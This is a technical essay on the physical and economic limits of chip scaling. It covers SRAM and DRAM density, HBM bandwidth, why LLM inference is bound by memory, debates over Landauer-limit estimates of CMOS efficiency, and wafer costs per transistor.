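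Chips use less energy on memory access by reusing the data they fetch. A number that takes 80 pJ to read from DRAM adds only 0.08 pJ to each operation if the chip uses it a thousand times. To reuse the number, the chip has to keep it nearby, in static random-access memory (SRAM).

### Why SRAM almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which holds the other's input steady. Four of the cell's six transistors form the inverters, and the other two, the access transistors, connect the loop to a pair of wires called bitlines. To read the cell, the surrounding circuits charge both bitlines and switch on the access transistors. The side of the cell that holds a zero then pulls its bitline down. To write, the circuits force one bitline low until the loop flips.

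Reading and writing an SRAM cell place opposite demands on its access transistors. If they are too strong, reading can accidentally flip the stored bit, and if they are too weak, writing fails. The balance has to be right in hundreds of millions of cells, and random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink. Fins made the balance harder to set because designers can adjust a transistor's strength only by whole fins.

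Designers have also made logic denser in ways that are not available for SRAM. They have removed tracks from logic cells and fins from their transistors, but the densest SRAM cells already use a single fin per transistor and share contacts with neighbouring cells. An SRAM cell is also two gate pitches long, and the gate pitch has stopped shrinking.

TSMC's N3 process was supposed to pack logic 1.6 to 1.7 times as densely as its predecessor, N5, but its SRAM cell was only about 5% smaller, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. In N3E, the version that followed N3, the SRAM cell described in Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* was no smaller than N5's.

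| TSMC process | SRAM cell area (square micrometres) | Density gain |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 | – |
| N3 | 0.0199 | about 1.7 over N5 (logic) |
| N3E | 0.021 | about 1.6 over N5 (logic) |
| N2 | 0.021 | over 1.15 over N3E (whole chip) |
| A14 (planned) | below 0.017 | 1.23 over N2 (logic) |

If a chip's area is half logic and half SRAM, and logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while SRAM density doesn't change, the chip shrinks by only 19%. It would shrink by 38% if both became 1.6 times as dense. SRAM then takes up more than 60% of the smaller chip. If the newer process costs over 23% more per unit of area, moving the design to it makes each chip more expensive.

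TSMC's N2 process increased SRAM density without shrinking the memory cell. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports that the density of whole memory blocks rose by about 10%, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. Nanosheet transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so TSMC could attach 512 cells to each bitline instead of 256 and use fewer supporting circuits. Cells now fill about four fifths of the block, so cutting the supporting circuits further could raise density by at most another quarter. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a smaller N2 cell area of 0.0175 square micrometres, which conflicts with the 0.021 in TSMC's own paper. Intel's 18A has the same cell area and density as N2, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025).

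A14 should finally bring a smaller SRAM cell. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that the conference paper TSMC will present on 12 December puts the cell below 0.017 square micrometres, at least 19% smaller than N2's. About 1.24 times as many cells would fit in the same area, matching the gain in logic for one generation. But the gain would follow a standstill of about eight years, as 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) points out. Averaged from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, SRAM cells would have become denser by less than 3% a year.

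CFETs, which stack transistors, may allow another large step before progress slows again. *Circuit-Technology Co-Optimization of SRAM Design in Advanced CMOS Nodes* estimates that they would improve the product of energy, delay and area by 50 to 70% between A14 and A5. Moving on to A3 would add only 10 to 20% and require a more complicated process.

### Moving cache to another layer

If SRAM gains little from the newest process, a manufacturer can make it on an older, cheaper one and stack it with the logic. AMD began doing this in 2022, when it bonded an extra piece of cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data, on top of a processor. Stacking saves area on the expensive layer and keeps the cache close to the logic. TSMC plans vertical connections 4.5 micrometres apart for A14, which allows about 49,000 per square millimetre.

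imec expects to move some cache to the interposer, the slab of silicon that links a processor to its memory. Always Be Curious reports that imec expects memory density there to rise from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, around 2041. With a single layer of ordinary SRAM, this would take cells less than a sixth of today's size. imec's plan also includes DRAM built into the interposer, and presumably much of the gain depends on that or on stacking several layers.

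### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

A DRAM cell has only one transistor and one capacitor, so it is much smaller than an SRAM cell and cheaper per bit. It stores a bit as charge on the capacitor. To read it, the chip first sets a bitline to half the supply voltage and then connects the capacitor to it. The bitline's voltage changes by

ΔV = (V/2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_line)

With a supply of 1.1 volts, a cell capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a bitline capacitance of 40 femtofarads, reading a DRAM cell changes the bitline's voltage by 0.11 volts. If the cell's capacitance halved, the change would fall to about 0.06 volts, and noise could more easily hide it. The cell's charge also leaks, so the chip must refresh every cell many times a second, and a smaller charge would need refreshing more often.

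The capacitance therefore has to stay roughly constant while the cell shrinks. Manufacturers build the capacitor as a tall, narrow column, whose capacitance is proportional to its circumference times its height. Halving the area of the cell makes the column 1.4 times narrower, so it has to be 1.4 times taller, and the ratio of height to width doubles. Such columns are hard to etch evenly and can lean and touch each other.

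Growth in DRAM capacity has slowed. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) note that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years. Quadrupling the capacity of 2014's 8-gigabit chips will take more than ten years.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips and places the stacks next to the processor on the interposer. The short distance allows far more connections than an ordinary memory module has. Bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin.

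| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Gigabytes per second per stack | Maximum capacity (gibibytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 |

Bandwidth per stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has grown 16-fold in 13 years, doubling about every three and a quarter years. HBM also uses less energy per bit. Reading a bit takes about 3 pJ with HBM4 and 29 pJ with an ordinary server memory module, calculated from Ma and Patterson's figures for power and bandwidth. But a stack still draws about 40 watts, so the eight stacks around one of Nvidia's Rubin processors draw about 320 watts.

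HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make and package. Ordinary DRAM became cheaper until all memory prices surged in 2026. HBM has been in short supply since 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

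Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's processors at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. One reason is that stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit along the edges of a processor. Doubling the processor's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of edge available for memory.

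### When bandwidth sets the speed

A processor can do no more operations per second than

min(P, B × I)

where P is its peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations that the program performs for each byte it reads. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes. A program that does fewer than about 300 operations per byte therefore leaves some of its arithmetic units idle.

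Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100 processors. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the processors must read every weight and use it in one multiplication and one addition.

- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations at 2 × 10¹⁵ per second take 0.07 milliseconds.
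- Reading: 140 gigabytes at 6.7 terabytes per second take 21 milliseconds.

The pair can produce at most 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are busy for about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore double the speed, while doubling the arithmetic speed would barely change it. Reading from memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic, at 5.6 joules per token (5 pJ per bit) compared with 0.02 joules (0.15 pJ per operation).

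Companies reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so each weight they read contributes to many tokens. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The two H100s have 20 gigabytes left over, enough for about 15 of the shorter conversations. Together, those 15 conversations could receive up to about 630 tokens per second, but reading from memory would still take over 20 times as long as the arithmetic.

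More processors allow larger batches, but they don't remove the limit. Even if the batch were so large that reading the weights added almost nothing per token, each token would still require reading 1.3 gigabytes of cache. That leaves little more than 100 operations per byte, about a third of what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Models with smaller caches, or caches stored in fewer bits, can perform more operations per byte.

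Training, by contrast, processes many tokens in parallel, as a model also does when it processes a prompt, so the chip can use each weight thousands of times after reading it. Arithmetic usually limits this work. A compute forecast based on peak operations per second is therefore more accurate for training than for running models.

Keeping the whole 140-gigabyte model in SRAM would avoid DRAM, but at N2's density the SRAM alone would cover about 29,000 square millimetres, the area of 36 H100 dies. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied only on SRAM, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

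Besides faster links between chips, Ma and Patterson favour two other approaches. One is to stack flash memory like HBM, which would hold about ten times as much data at similar bandwidth. Flash is slow to respond and wears out with repeated writing, so it could store a model's weights but not its key-value cache. The other is to stack logic and DRAM together. Doing some of the computation in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but cut the power needed to move data to between a half and a third. A custom design with denser connections could also raise the bandwidth. The stack would be harder to cool, so Ma and Patterson suggest running its logic slowly and at low voltage. This would slow token generation only slightly, because most of the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle for lack of data.

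## How far energy efficiency can still rise

Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation, including the energy used to move data around the chip. Two estimates of how far CMOS could lower that figure both start from the Landauer limit. Cannell estimated that the graphics processors of 2021 used 10 to 100 times the minimum energy for the logic they perform. Ho and colleagues estimated that CMOS could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a likely range of 50 to 1,000. The estimates differ mainly because of their assumptions about wires and voltage.

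### What it costs to erase a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. Beforehand the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards only one is left. The laws that govern particles never merge two histories into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, as extra disorder in the surroundings. One bit of disorder at temperature T amounts to heat of at least

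kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

This limit equals 0.018 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains by crossing 1 volt. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of this heat. Physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a pair of wells and tracked it as it flipped from one to the other.

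A useful bit also has to withstand thermal noise, which takes an energy barrier tens of times higher than the Landauer limit. It doesn't follow that erasing the bit must release all of that energy. Suppose a particle in the left well means 0 and a particle in the right well means 1. A patient operator can erase the bit in four steps:

1. Remove the wall between the wells.
2. Slowly raise the right well.
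3. Put the wall back.
4. Lower the right well, which is now almost certainly empty.

Raising the right well takes work only while the particle is in it. When the well is at height E, the particle spends a fraction 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)) of its time there. The average work is therefore

∫₀^∞ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2

If the operator raises the well slowly and stops at 40 kT, the failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the average work is still almost exactly the Landauer limit. If the operator instead raises it to 40 kT all at once, the particle is in the well half the time, so the average work is 20 kT, or 29 times the limit.

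An operation can be reliable and use little energy if it runs slowly. Computers need to run fast, however, and *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) derives general trade-offs in which faster and more accurate operations necessarily dissipate more energy.

Ordinary CMOS charges and discharges its capacitors abruptly, turning CV² into heat in each full cycle. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) finds that erasure in CMOS memory is far from the Landauer limit, largely because of the heat from discharging the capacitors that store the bit. In that model, DRAM wastes the least energy and makes the fewest errors when it operates extremely slowly, but such slow operation is of little use in a processor.

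A rough calculation gives the smallest CV² that a reliable CMOS circuit could use. If the next gate switches at half the supply voltage, noise has to move the wire's voltage by V/2 to cause an error, which takes an energy of ½C(V/2)², or CV²/8. An H100 makes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second if a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. To limit it to about one error a week, the error rate has to be around 10⁻²⁵ per switch, which requires CV²/8 to be at least 58 kT. CV² must then be at least 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, over 600 times the Landauer limit.

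Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, used a more detailed model that follows individual electrons through a pair of inverters holding one bit. As in the simpler model, the typical time between errors grew exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. They also linked several of these units in a chain, so that each helps correct its neighbours. This made errors rarer, but raising the voltage achieved the same stability with less energy.

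Murphy and colleagues used a capacitance of 50 attofarads (5 × 10⁻¹⁷ farads), about the lowest in modern transistors. By the rough rule above, a node with this capacitance needs only 0.2 volts to keep noise errors down to one in 10²⁵. At 0.7 volts, it uses 13 times as much energy. Leakage and the need for speed, rather than thermal noise, therefore keep today's supply voltages up.

### Cannell's estimate

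*Brain Efficiency* takes 1 eV, about 56 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable bit. Cannell gives the matching error rate as 10⁻²⁵, which would mean about two errors a month in a graphics processor. But the formula for thermal errors, e^(−E/kT), gives about 10⁻¹⁷ for 1 eV at room temperature, or around a hundred errors a second in the same processor. An error rate of 10⁻²⁵ takes about 1.5 eV, which is close enough to 1 eV for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

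The essay then applies this energy to wires. It treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about as long as the wavelength of an electron with the energy of the bit, which is 1.2 nm at 1 eV. Passing the bit from one tile to the next uses the energy of one bit. A reliable signal therefore needs about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. With a tenth of the voltage and complex error correction, this might fall to 10 femtojoules. Since a real wire at 0.7 volts uses about 100 femtojoules per millimetre for a full cycle, Cannell concluded that there was little room to make wires more efficient.

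For a whole graphics processor of 2021, the calculation runs roughly as follows.

1. Ten billion transistors run at a billion cycles per second, and half of them switch in each cycle. That makes 5 × 10¹⁸ switches per second.
2. At 1 eV per switch, the minimum power is 0.8 watts.
3. A real processor uses on the order of 100 watts, about a hundred times as much.
4. Each transistor also needs perhaps ten tiles of wire, which raises the minimum to about 9 watts. The remaining gap is about tenfold.

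The result is sensitive to the assumed share of transistors that switch in each cycle. Ho and colleagues put this share at about 10%. With that figure, the same arithmetic gives a gap of about 600-fold without wires and 60-fold with them.

Cannell also cites a lower figure, based on *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law* (Cavin, Lugli and Zhirnov, 2012), which argues that electronic switches become very leaky as their features approach a few nanometres. As Cannell reads it, the paper's model of the last CMOS devices allows about 100 times the transistor density of 2021 but only about three times the energy efficiency. A graphics processor could then have 3 trillion transistors, but running them all at gigahertz speeds would take an unrealistic 10 kilowatts. Cannell therefore expected density to rise much further than efficiency, with much of the chip switched off or in need of extreme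 cooling.

Nvidia's B200 already does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. Some of that gain came from better design, while the projected threefold limit covers only the energy efficiency of the devices themselves. The gain is therefore consistent with the projection, but it shows that a limit on devices is a poor guide to how much whole chips can improve.

### Does a reliable bit have to cost 1 eV?

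Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's essay and puzzled that so few people had discussed it, but couldn't judge whether it was correct, so he offered a prize for checking its technical claims (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, 2023). DaemonicSigil had just attacked the essay's starting point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), which traces the 1 eV figure to a passage by Michael Frank, a researcher on reversible computing. The passage assumes that a circuit loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, but Frank explains later in the same paper that a circuit could recover part of that energy.

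Cannell replied that every conventional computer does throw the energy away, and that the essay had set limits only for conventional, irreversible machines. Cannell also agreed that "limits for conventional computation" would be better wording than a general reference to thermodynamic limits.

The argument continued in the comments on DaemonicSigil's *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, which analyses a slow erasure much like the one above. Cannell objected that kT ln 2 was only an average over many attempts, and asked for a way to erase one particular bit reliably. Cannell also argued that lowering a 40 kT wall amounts to moving another bit, which then takes energy to erase. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves on the same schedule every time, so its movement creates no information to erase.

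DaemonicSigil was right about the physics. The energy is an average, while each individual erasure succeeds with near certainty. Frank, who joined the discussion, confirmed that the higher figure applied to conventional circuits and that more complicated procedures could come closer to kT ln 2. But these procedures generally take more time, Frank added, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to operate the controls.

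Superconducting circuits may be able to do this in practice. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) models a design in which the error rate depends on the height of the barrier, while the heat depends only on the temperature. With imperfectly matched components, a whole chip would dissipate about seven times the Landauer limit. A CMOS circuit that discharges its capacitors abruptly cannot separate heat from barrier height in this way, so Cannell's 1 eV remains a reasonable figure for the energy barrier in CMOS. The CV² that a reliable CMOS node needs is about 12 times as large.

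### Does a wire have a minimum cost per nanometre?

The tile model of wires is less well supported. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals without the energy loss the model predicts, but considered both impractical for the short connections on a chip, so the dispute is about ordinary metal wires.

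A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that, in the standard account, energy loss in such wires depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage, not on tiles. With a capacitance of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, the commenter calculated a loss of 70 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt, which is close to Cannell's figure. At 0.1 volts, the calculated loss would be a hundred times smaller.

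Dividing one electron's charge by 1 volt and by a tile length of 1.23 nm also gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. Cannell took this agreement as confirmation, thinking it almost impossible that the tile model could predict the value without capturing the same physics. But the match depends on choosing 1 volt. At 0.1 volts, the electron's wavelength, and so the tile length, is 3.9 nm, and the same calculation gives about three times the capacitance. Lowering the voltage on a real wire doesn't change its capacitance.

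The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) explains the objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* with the example of a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises almost evenly along its whole length. No part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour, so no bit is overwritten at each nanometre and there is no reason for the Landauer limit to apply there.

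In that analysis, chip wires waste energy because they run at the same voltage as transistors. A wire could carry a bit reliably at about 0.7 millivolts, which is well above its electrical noise, but a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch on and off properly. The wire therefore runs at nearly a thousand times the voltage it needs and uses up to a million times the energy. Avoiding this would take a different kind of switch, or billions of tiny voltage converters. Byrnes thinks several such devices are physically sound but doesn't particularly expect commercial versions soon.

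A coaxial cable provides a numerical counterexample to Cannell's bound. Ege Erdil, who later co-wrote the 2023 paper on CMOS limits, had suggested testing the bound on a long cable but doubted that the cable would break it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation that another participant, spxtr, then made. One watt enters 100 metres of cable at 5 gigahertz, and the cable turns about 0.9 watts into heat. Given the thermal noise, the output signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the lower of Cannell's two figures. The calculation leaves out the equipment at each end, and a cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, but the result still shows that Cannell's bound is not a universal minimum for metal wires.

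Cannell's sources don't seem to support the tile model either. According to a commenter on Byrnes's essay who had read the sources, Cavin and Zhirnov use tiles to describe a switch that copies its output to about four neighbours in the densest possible circuit, and they use the ordinary capacitance formula for longer connections.

Cannell responded by narrowing the claim, saying that "fundamental" had referred only to a trade-off between size and energy in circuits that pack components as tightly as possible and represent bits with single electrons. Larger wires could be more efficient, and carbon nanotubes might carry a bit for a thousandth of the energy, though more slowly. Cannell also argued that because nerve fibres and copper wires use similar energy per bit and per nanometre, evolution and engineering had probably both reached a hard limit. The similarity is suggestive, but it could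 also arise because nerves and chips both happen to need relatively high voltages.

In a footnote to the prize announcement, Gietelink Oldenziel called DaemonicSigil's objection unconvincing because the essay clearly excluded exotic computers. Three months and more than 100 comments later, Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible but judged the tile model "likely invalid". The physics supports that judgment. The energy used by a chip's wires depends on their capacitance and voltage, so any lower limit on that energy has to come from how far those can fall.

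### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Ho and colleagues built their estimate on exactly these quantities. The energy of one operation is

E = Q_S · N_T + C_L · L · N · V²

The first term covers transistors, where Q_S is the heat released each time a transistor switches and N_T is the number of switches per operation. The second covers wires, where C_L is the capacitance per unit of length, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The formula omits leakage, which is expected to be negligible in an optimised chip, and brief short circuits during switching, which add at most about half. It uses a 4-bit operation because shorter numbers need less energy and the aim is an upper bound on efficiency.

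The table gives the range for each parameter. The midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together.

| Parameter | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S, energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| N_T, transistor switches per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| C_L, wire capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 |
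| L, average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| N, wires charged per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The range for Q_S runs from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability. Its midpoint is 1.1 eV, almost the same as Cannell's figure. The low end looks too optimistic for a digital circuit, because a barrier that low (3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) would fail about once in 1,400 attempts.

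Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches per operation from a compact 4-bit multiplier. They assumed that a better design could reduce its 368 transistors to 300 and that only a tenth would switch in each operation, which gives the low estimate of 30. For the high estimate, they added ten times as many transistors for control and other overheads, and assumed that all of them switch. Overheads of this size seem realistic, judging by the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

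The wire lengths are calculated from gate pitches. The H100 is estimated to have about 240 nm of wire per transistor, or five times its gate pitch. This estimate comes from assigning the chip's whole 700 watts to wires at 1 volt, although transistors use some of that power and the real voltage is lower. The two simplifications nearly cancel, since the result is 245 nm if wires take half the power at 0.7 volts. The high end of the range uses the 38 nm pitch that an industry roadmap projected for 2037, and the low end assumes a pitch of 2.5 nm.

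The low end of the capacitance range is a tenth of today's value. Even in a vacuum, a wire would reach this value only if its neighbours were about 16 times its radius away, which would make dense packing hard. The voltage range excludes the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts as unrealistic.

At the midpoints, the two terms are almost equal:

- Transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
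- Wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ m × 300 × 0.06 V² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The total of 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because it comes from sampling the parameter ranges. Each parameter was drawn at random from a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling within the range is equally likely. In some draws the parameters varied together, since capacitance, wire length and voltage might not be independent. The published estimate is the geometric mean of the results.

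Sampling transistor and wire energies, rather than using their midpoints, lowers the efficiency estimate because the two energies are added together. If transistors use ten times their midpoint energy and wires use a tenth of theirs, efficiency drops to 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. In the reverse case, it drops to 1.8 × 10¹⁵. A low value for one can't offset a high value for the other, so uncertainty about either lowers the average.

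The paper's summary table gives the limit from wires alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but the listed ranges give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The published values result from multiplying by V instead of V². This error probably didn't affect the main result. Sampling the parameters independently with V² gives about 5 × 10¹⁵, while using V gives about half that.

Ho and colleagues converted the result to 16 bits to compare it with the H100. A simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation in the samples is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Their summary rounds this to between 50 and 1,000.

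### Why the two estimates differ

The published numbers are enough to compare the estimates term by term, which neither side did. The next table starts from the H100 as the paper describes it and applies the model's ranges to the wire that each switch must charge.

| | H100 | Pessimistic end | Midpoint | Optimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
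| Wire per switch (nanometres) | 240 | 190 | 49 | 12.5 |
| Capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Wire energy per switch (joules) | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Improvement | 1 | 3.5 | 260 | 19,000 |

At the pessimistic end, the energy efficiency of wires rises only 3.5-fold, close to the threefold gain that Cannell took from Cavin and colleagues. At the midpoint it rises about 260-fold, the product of a factor of 17 from lower voltage, 4.9 from shorter wires and 3.2 from lower capacitance. Assuming a more realistic starting voltage of 0.7 volts roughly halves both gains, to 1.7-fold and about 130-fold.

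The disagreement is mostly about how far voltage can fall and how short wires can get. Transistors hardly matter to it, since both sides put the energy of a switch at about 1 eV. The number of switches per 16-bit operation hardly matters either, because it falls only about threefold, from 14,800 for the H100 to 4,800 at the model's midpoint.

Current plans support the pessimistic end of the range, at least until the late 2030s. On imec's roadmap, logic becomes 3.25 times denser by 2038. If wires shorten in proportion to the distance between transistors, a 240 nm wire would shrink to about 133 nm. If the supply voltage also falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and capacitance per unit length stays the same, wire energy per switch would fall by a factor of about 2.5. Getting near the midpoint of the range would require gates about 10 nm apart, a quarter of the spacing on that roadmap, and a supply voltage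 near the threshold voltage of today's transistors, where circuits run much more slowly.

The optimistic end of the range is physically impossible. A wire with that capacitance at 0.1 volts would hold a charge of 0.16 electrons, and charging it would use less energy than the Landauer limit. The midpoint has a milder version of the same problem. Its wires and transistors together use 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, so by the CV²/8 rule, noise would cause an error about once in 50,000 switches.

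The savings from shorter wires and lower voltages therefore can't be fully combined. With the 48 attofarads of wire per switch in today's chips, 0.2 volts would be enough to resist noise. At the model's midpoint, a wire and the gates it drives would have a capacitance of about 6 attofarads and need nearly 0.6 volts. In both cases, a circuit with one error in 10²⁵ switches uses at least 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, about 1/25 of what the H100 uses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capacitance, wire length and voltage may depend on one another in ways their model neglects.

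By coincidence, Cannell's minimum of 1 eV for a transistor plus 10 eV for its wires is nearly the same energy, at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. His estimate may therefore be about right for reliable CMOS, even though the tile model behind it is wrong. With the threefold reduction in switches as well, efficiency could rise to about 75 times that of the H100. This is within Ho and colleagues' range but well below their central estimate. AI arithmetic can tolerate some errors, so the multipliers could use less energy, but the circuits that control them could not.

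### Headroom over current chips

Chips have improved since the H100. Nvidia rates its 2024 B200 at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations or 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, at 1,000 watts. Both figures exclude a feature that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros.

| Chip and format | Operations per joule | Headroom to the central estimate | Headroom with one noise error in 10²⁵ switches |
|---|---|---|---|
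| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 | about 75 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹² | about 130 | about 50 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10¹² | about 520 | about 190 |

Each further doubling in efficiency halves these figures, and at recent rates a doubling takes two to two and a half years.

Headroom is four times larger at 4 bits than at 16 bits because the model assumes that 4-bit operations need a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit ones. On the B200 they need a quarter, partly because the amount of data moved shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. The chip also adds up its 4-bit products at higher precision, while the model counts only a 4-bit multiplier. The 4-bit figure may therefore overstate what a usable chip could gain.

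The model's larger omission is the energy used to access memory. To get an upper bound, Ho and colleagues assume that a typical wire connects neighbouring transistors. At their central estimate, a 16-bit operation would use 0.0034 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM today uses as much energy as 23,000 such operations. Even if the chip used each number a thousand times per read, total efficiency would reach only about eight times the H100's, or about 14 times with HBM4, which uses about 3 picojoules per bit. To approach a 200-fold improvement, engineers would also have to greatly reduce the energy used to access memory or reuse each number tens of thousands of times.

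## What each further step costs

Denser and more efficient chips are physically possible, but a manufacturer will develop a new process only if customers pay enough to cover its cost. Every process has large fixed costs: years of research, new machines, a factory, and new designs from each customer. If those costs rise with each generation while the improvement shrinks, at some point the next process would work but lose money.

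### What a transistor costs

TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and charges its customers by the wafer. The cost of one transistor is

W / (n × Y × T)

where W is the price of a finished wafer, n is the number of chips that fit on it, Y is the yield (the share of chips that work) and T is the number of transistors on each chip.

Yield depends on the size of the chip. If a wafer has an average of D defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, a chip of area A has an average of DA defects. The probability that it has none is

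Y = e^(−DA)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work, but only 44% of chips the size of Nvidia's H100 would. Designers of large chips therefore include spare circuits. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so many chips with a defect are still usable.

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. TechNode reported in October 2025 that an N2 wafer would cost about $30,000, compared with $25,000 to $27,000 for N3. N2 is about 15% denser than N3. The table applies these figures to a phone chip with 20 billion transistors and an AI chip with 160 billion. The defect densities are assumptions, and the calculation allows for chips lost at the wafer's edge but not for spare circuits on the chip.

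| Chip and process | Area (mm²) | Defects per cm² | Wafer price | Good chips per wafer | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, N3 | 100 | 0.1 | $26,000 | 579 | $2.24 |
| Phone chip, N2 | 87 | 0.1 | $30,000 | 680 | $2.21 |
| Phone chip, N2 | 87 | 0.2 | $30,000 | 623 | $2.41 |
| AI chip, N3 | 800 | 0.1 | $26,000 | 29 | $5.58 |
| AI chip, N2 | 696 | 0.1 | $30,000 | 38 | $4.92 |
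| AI chip, N2 | 696 | 0.2 | $30,000 | 19 | $9.87 |

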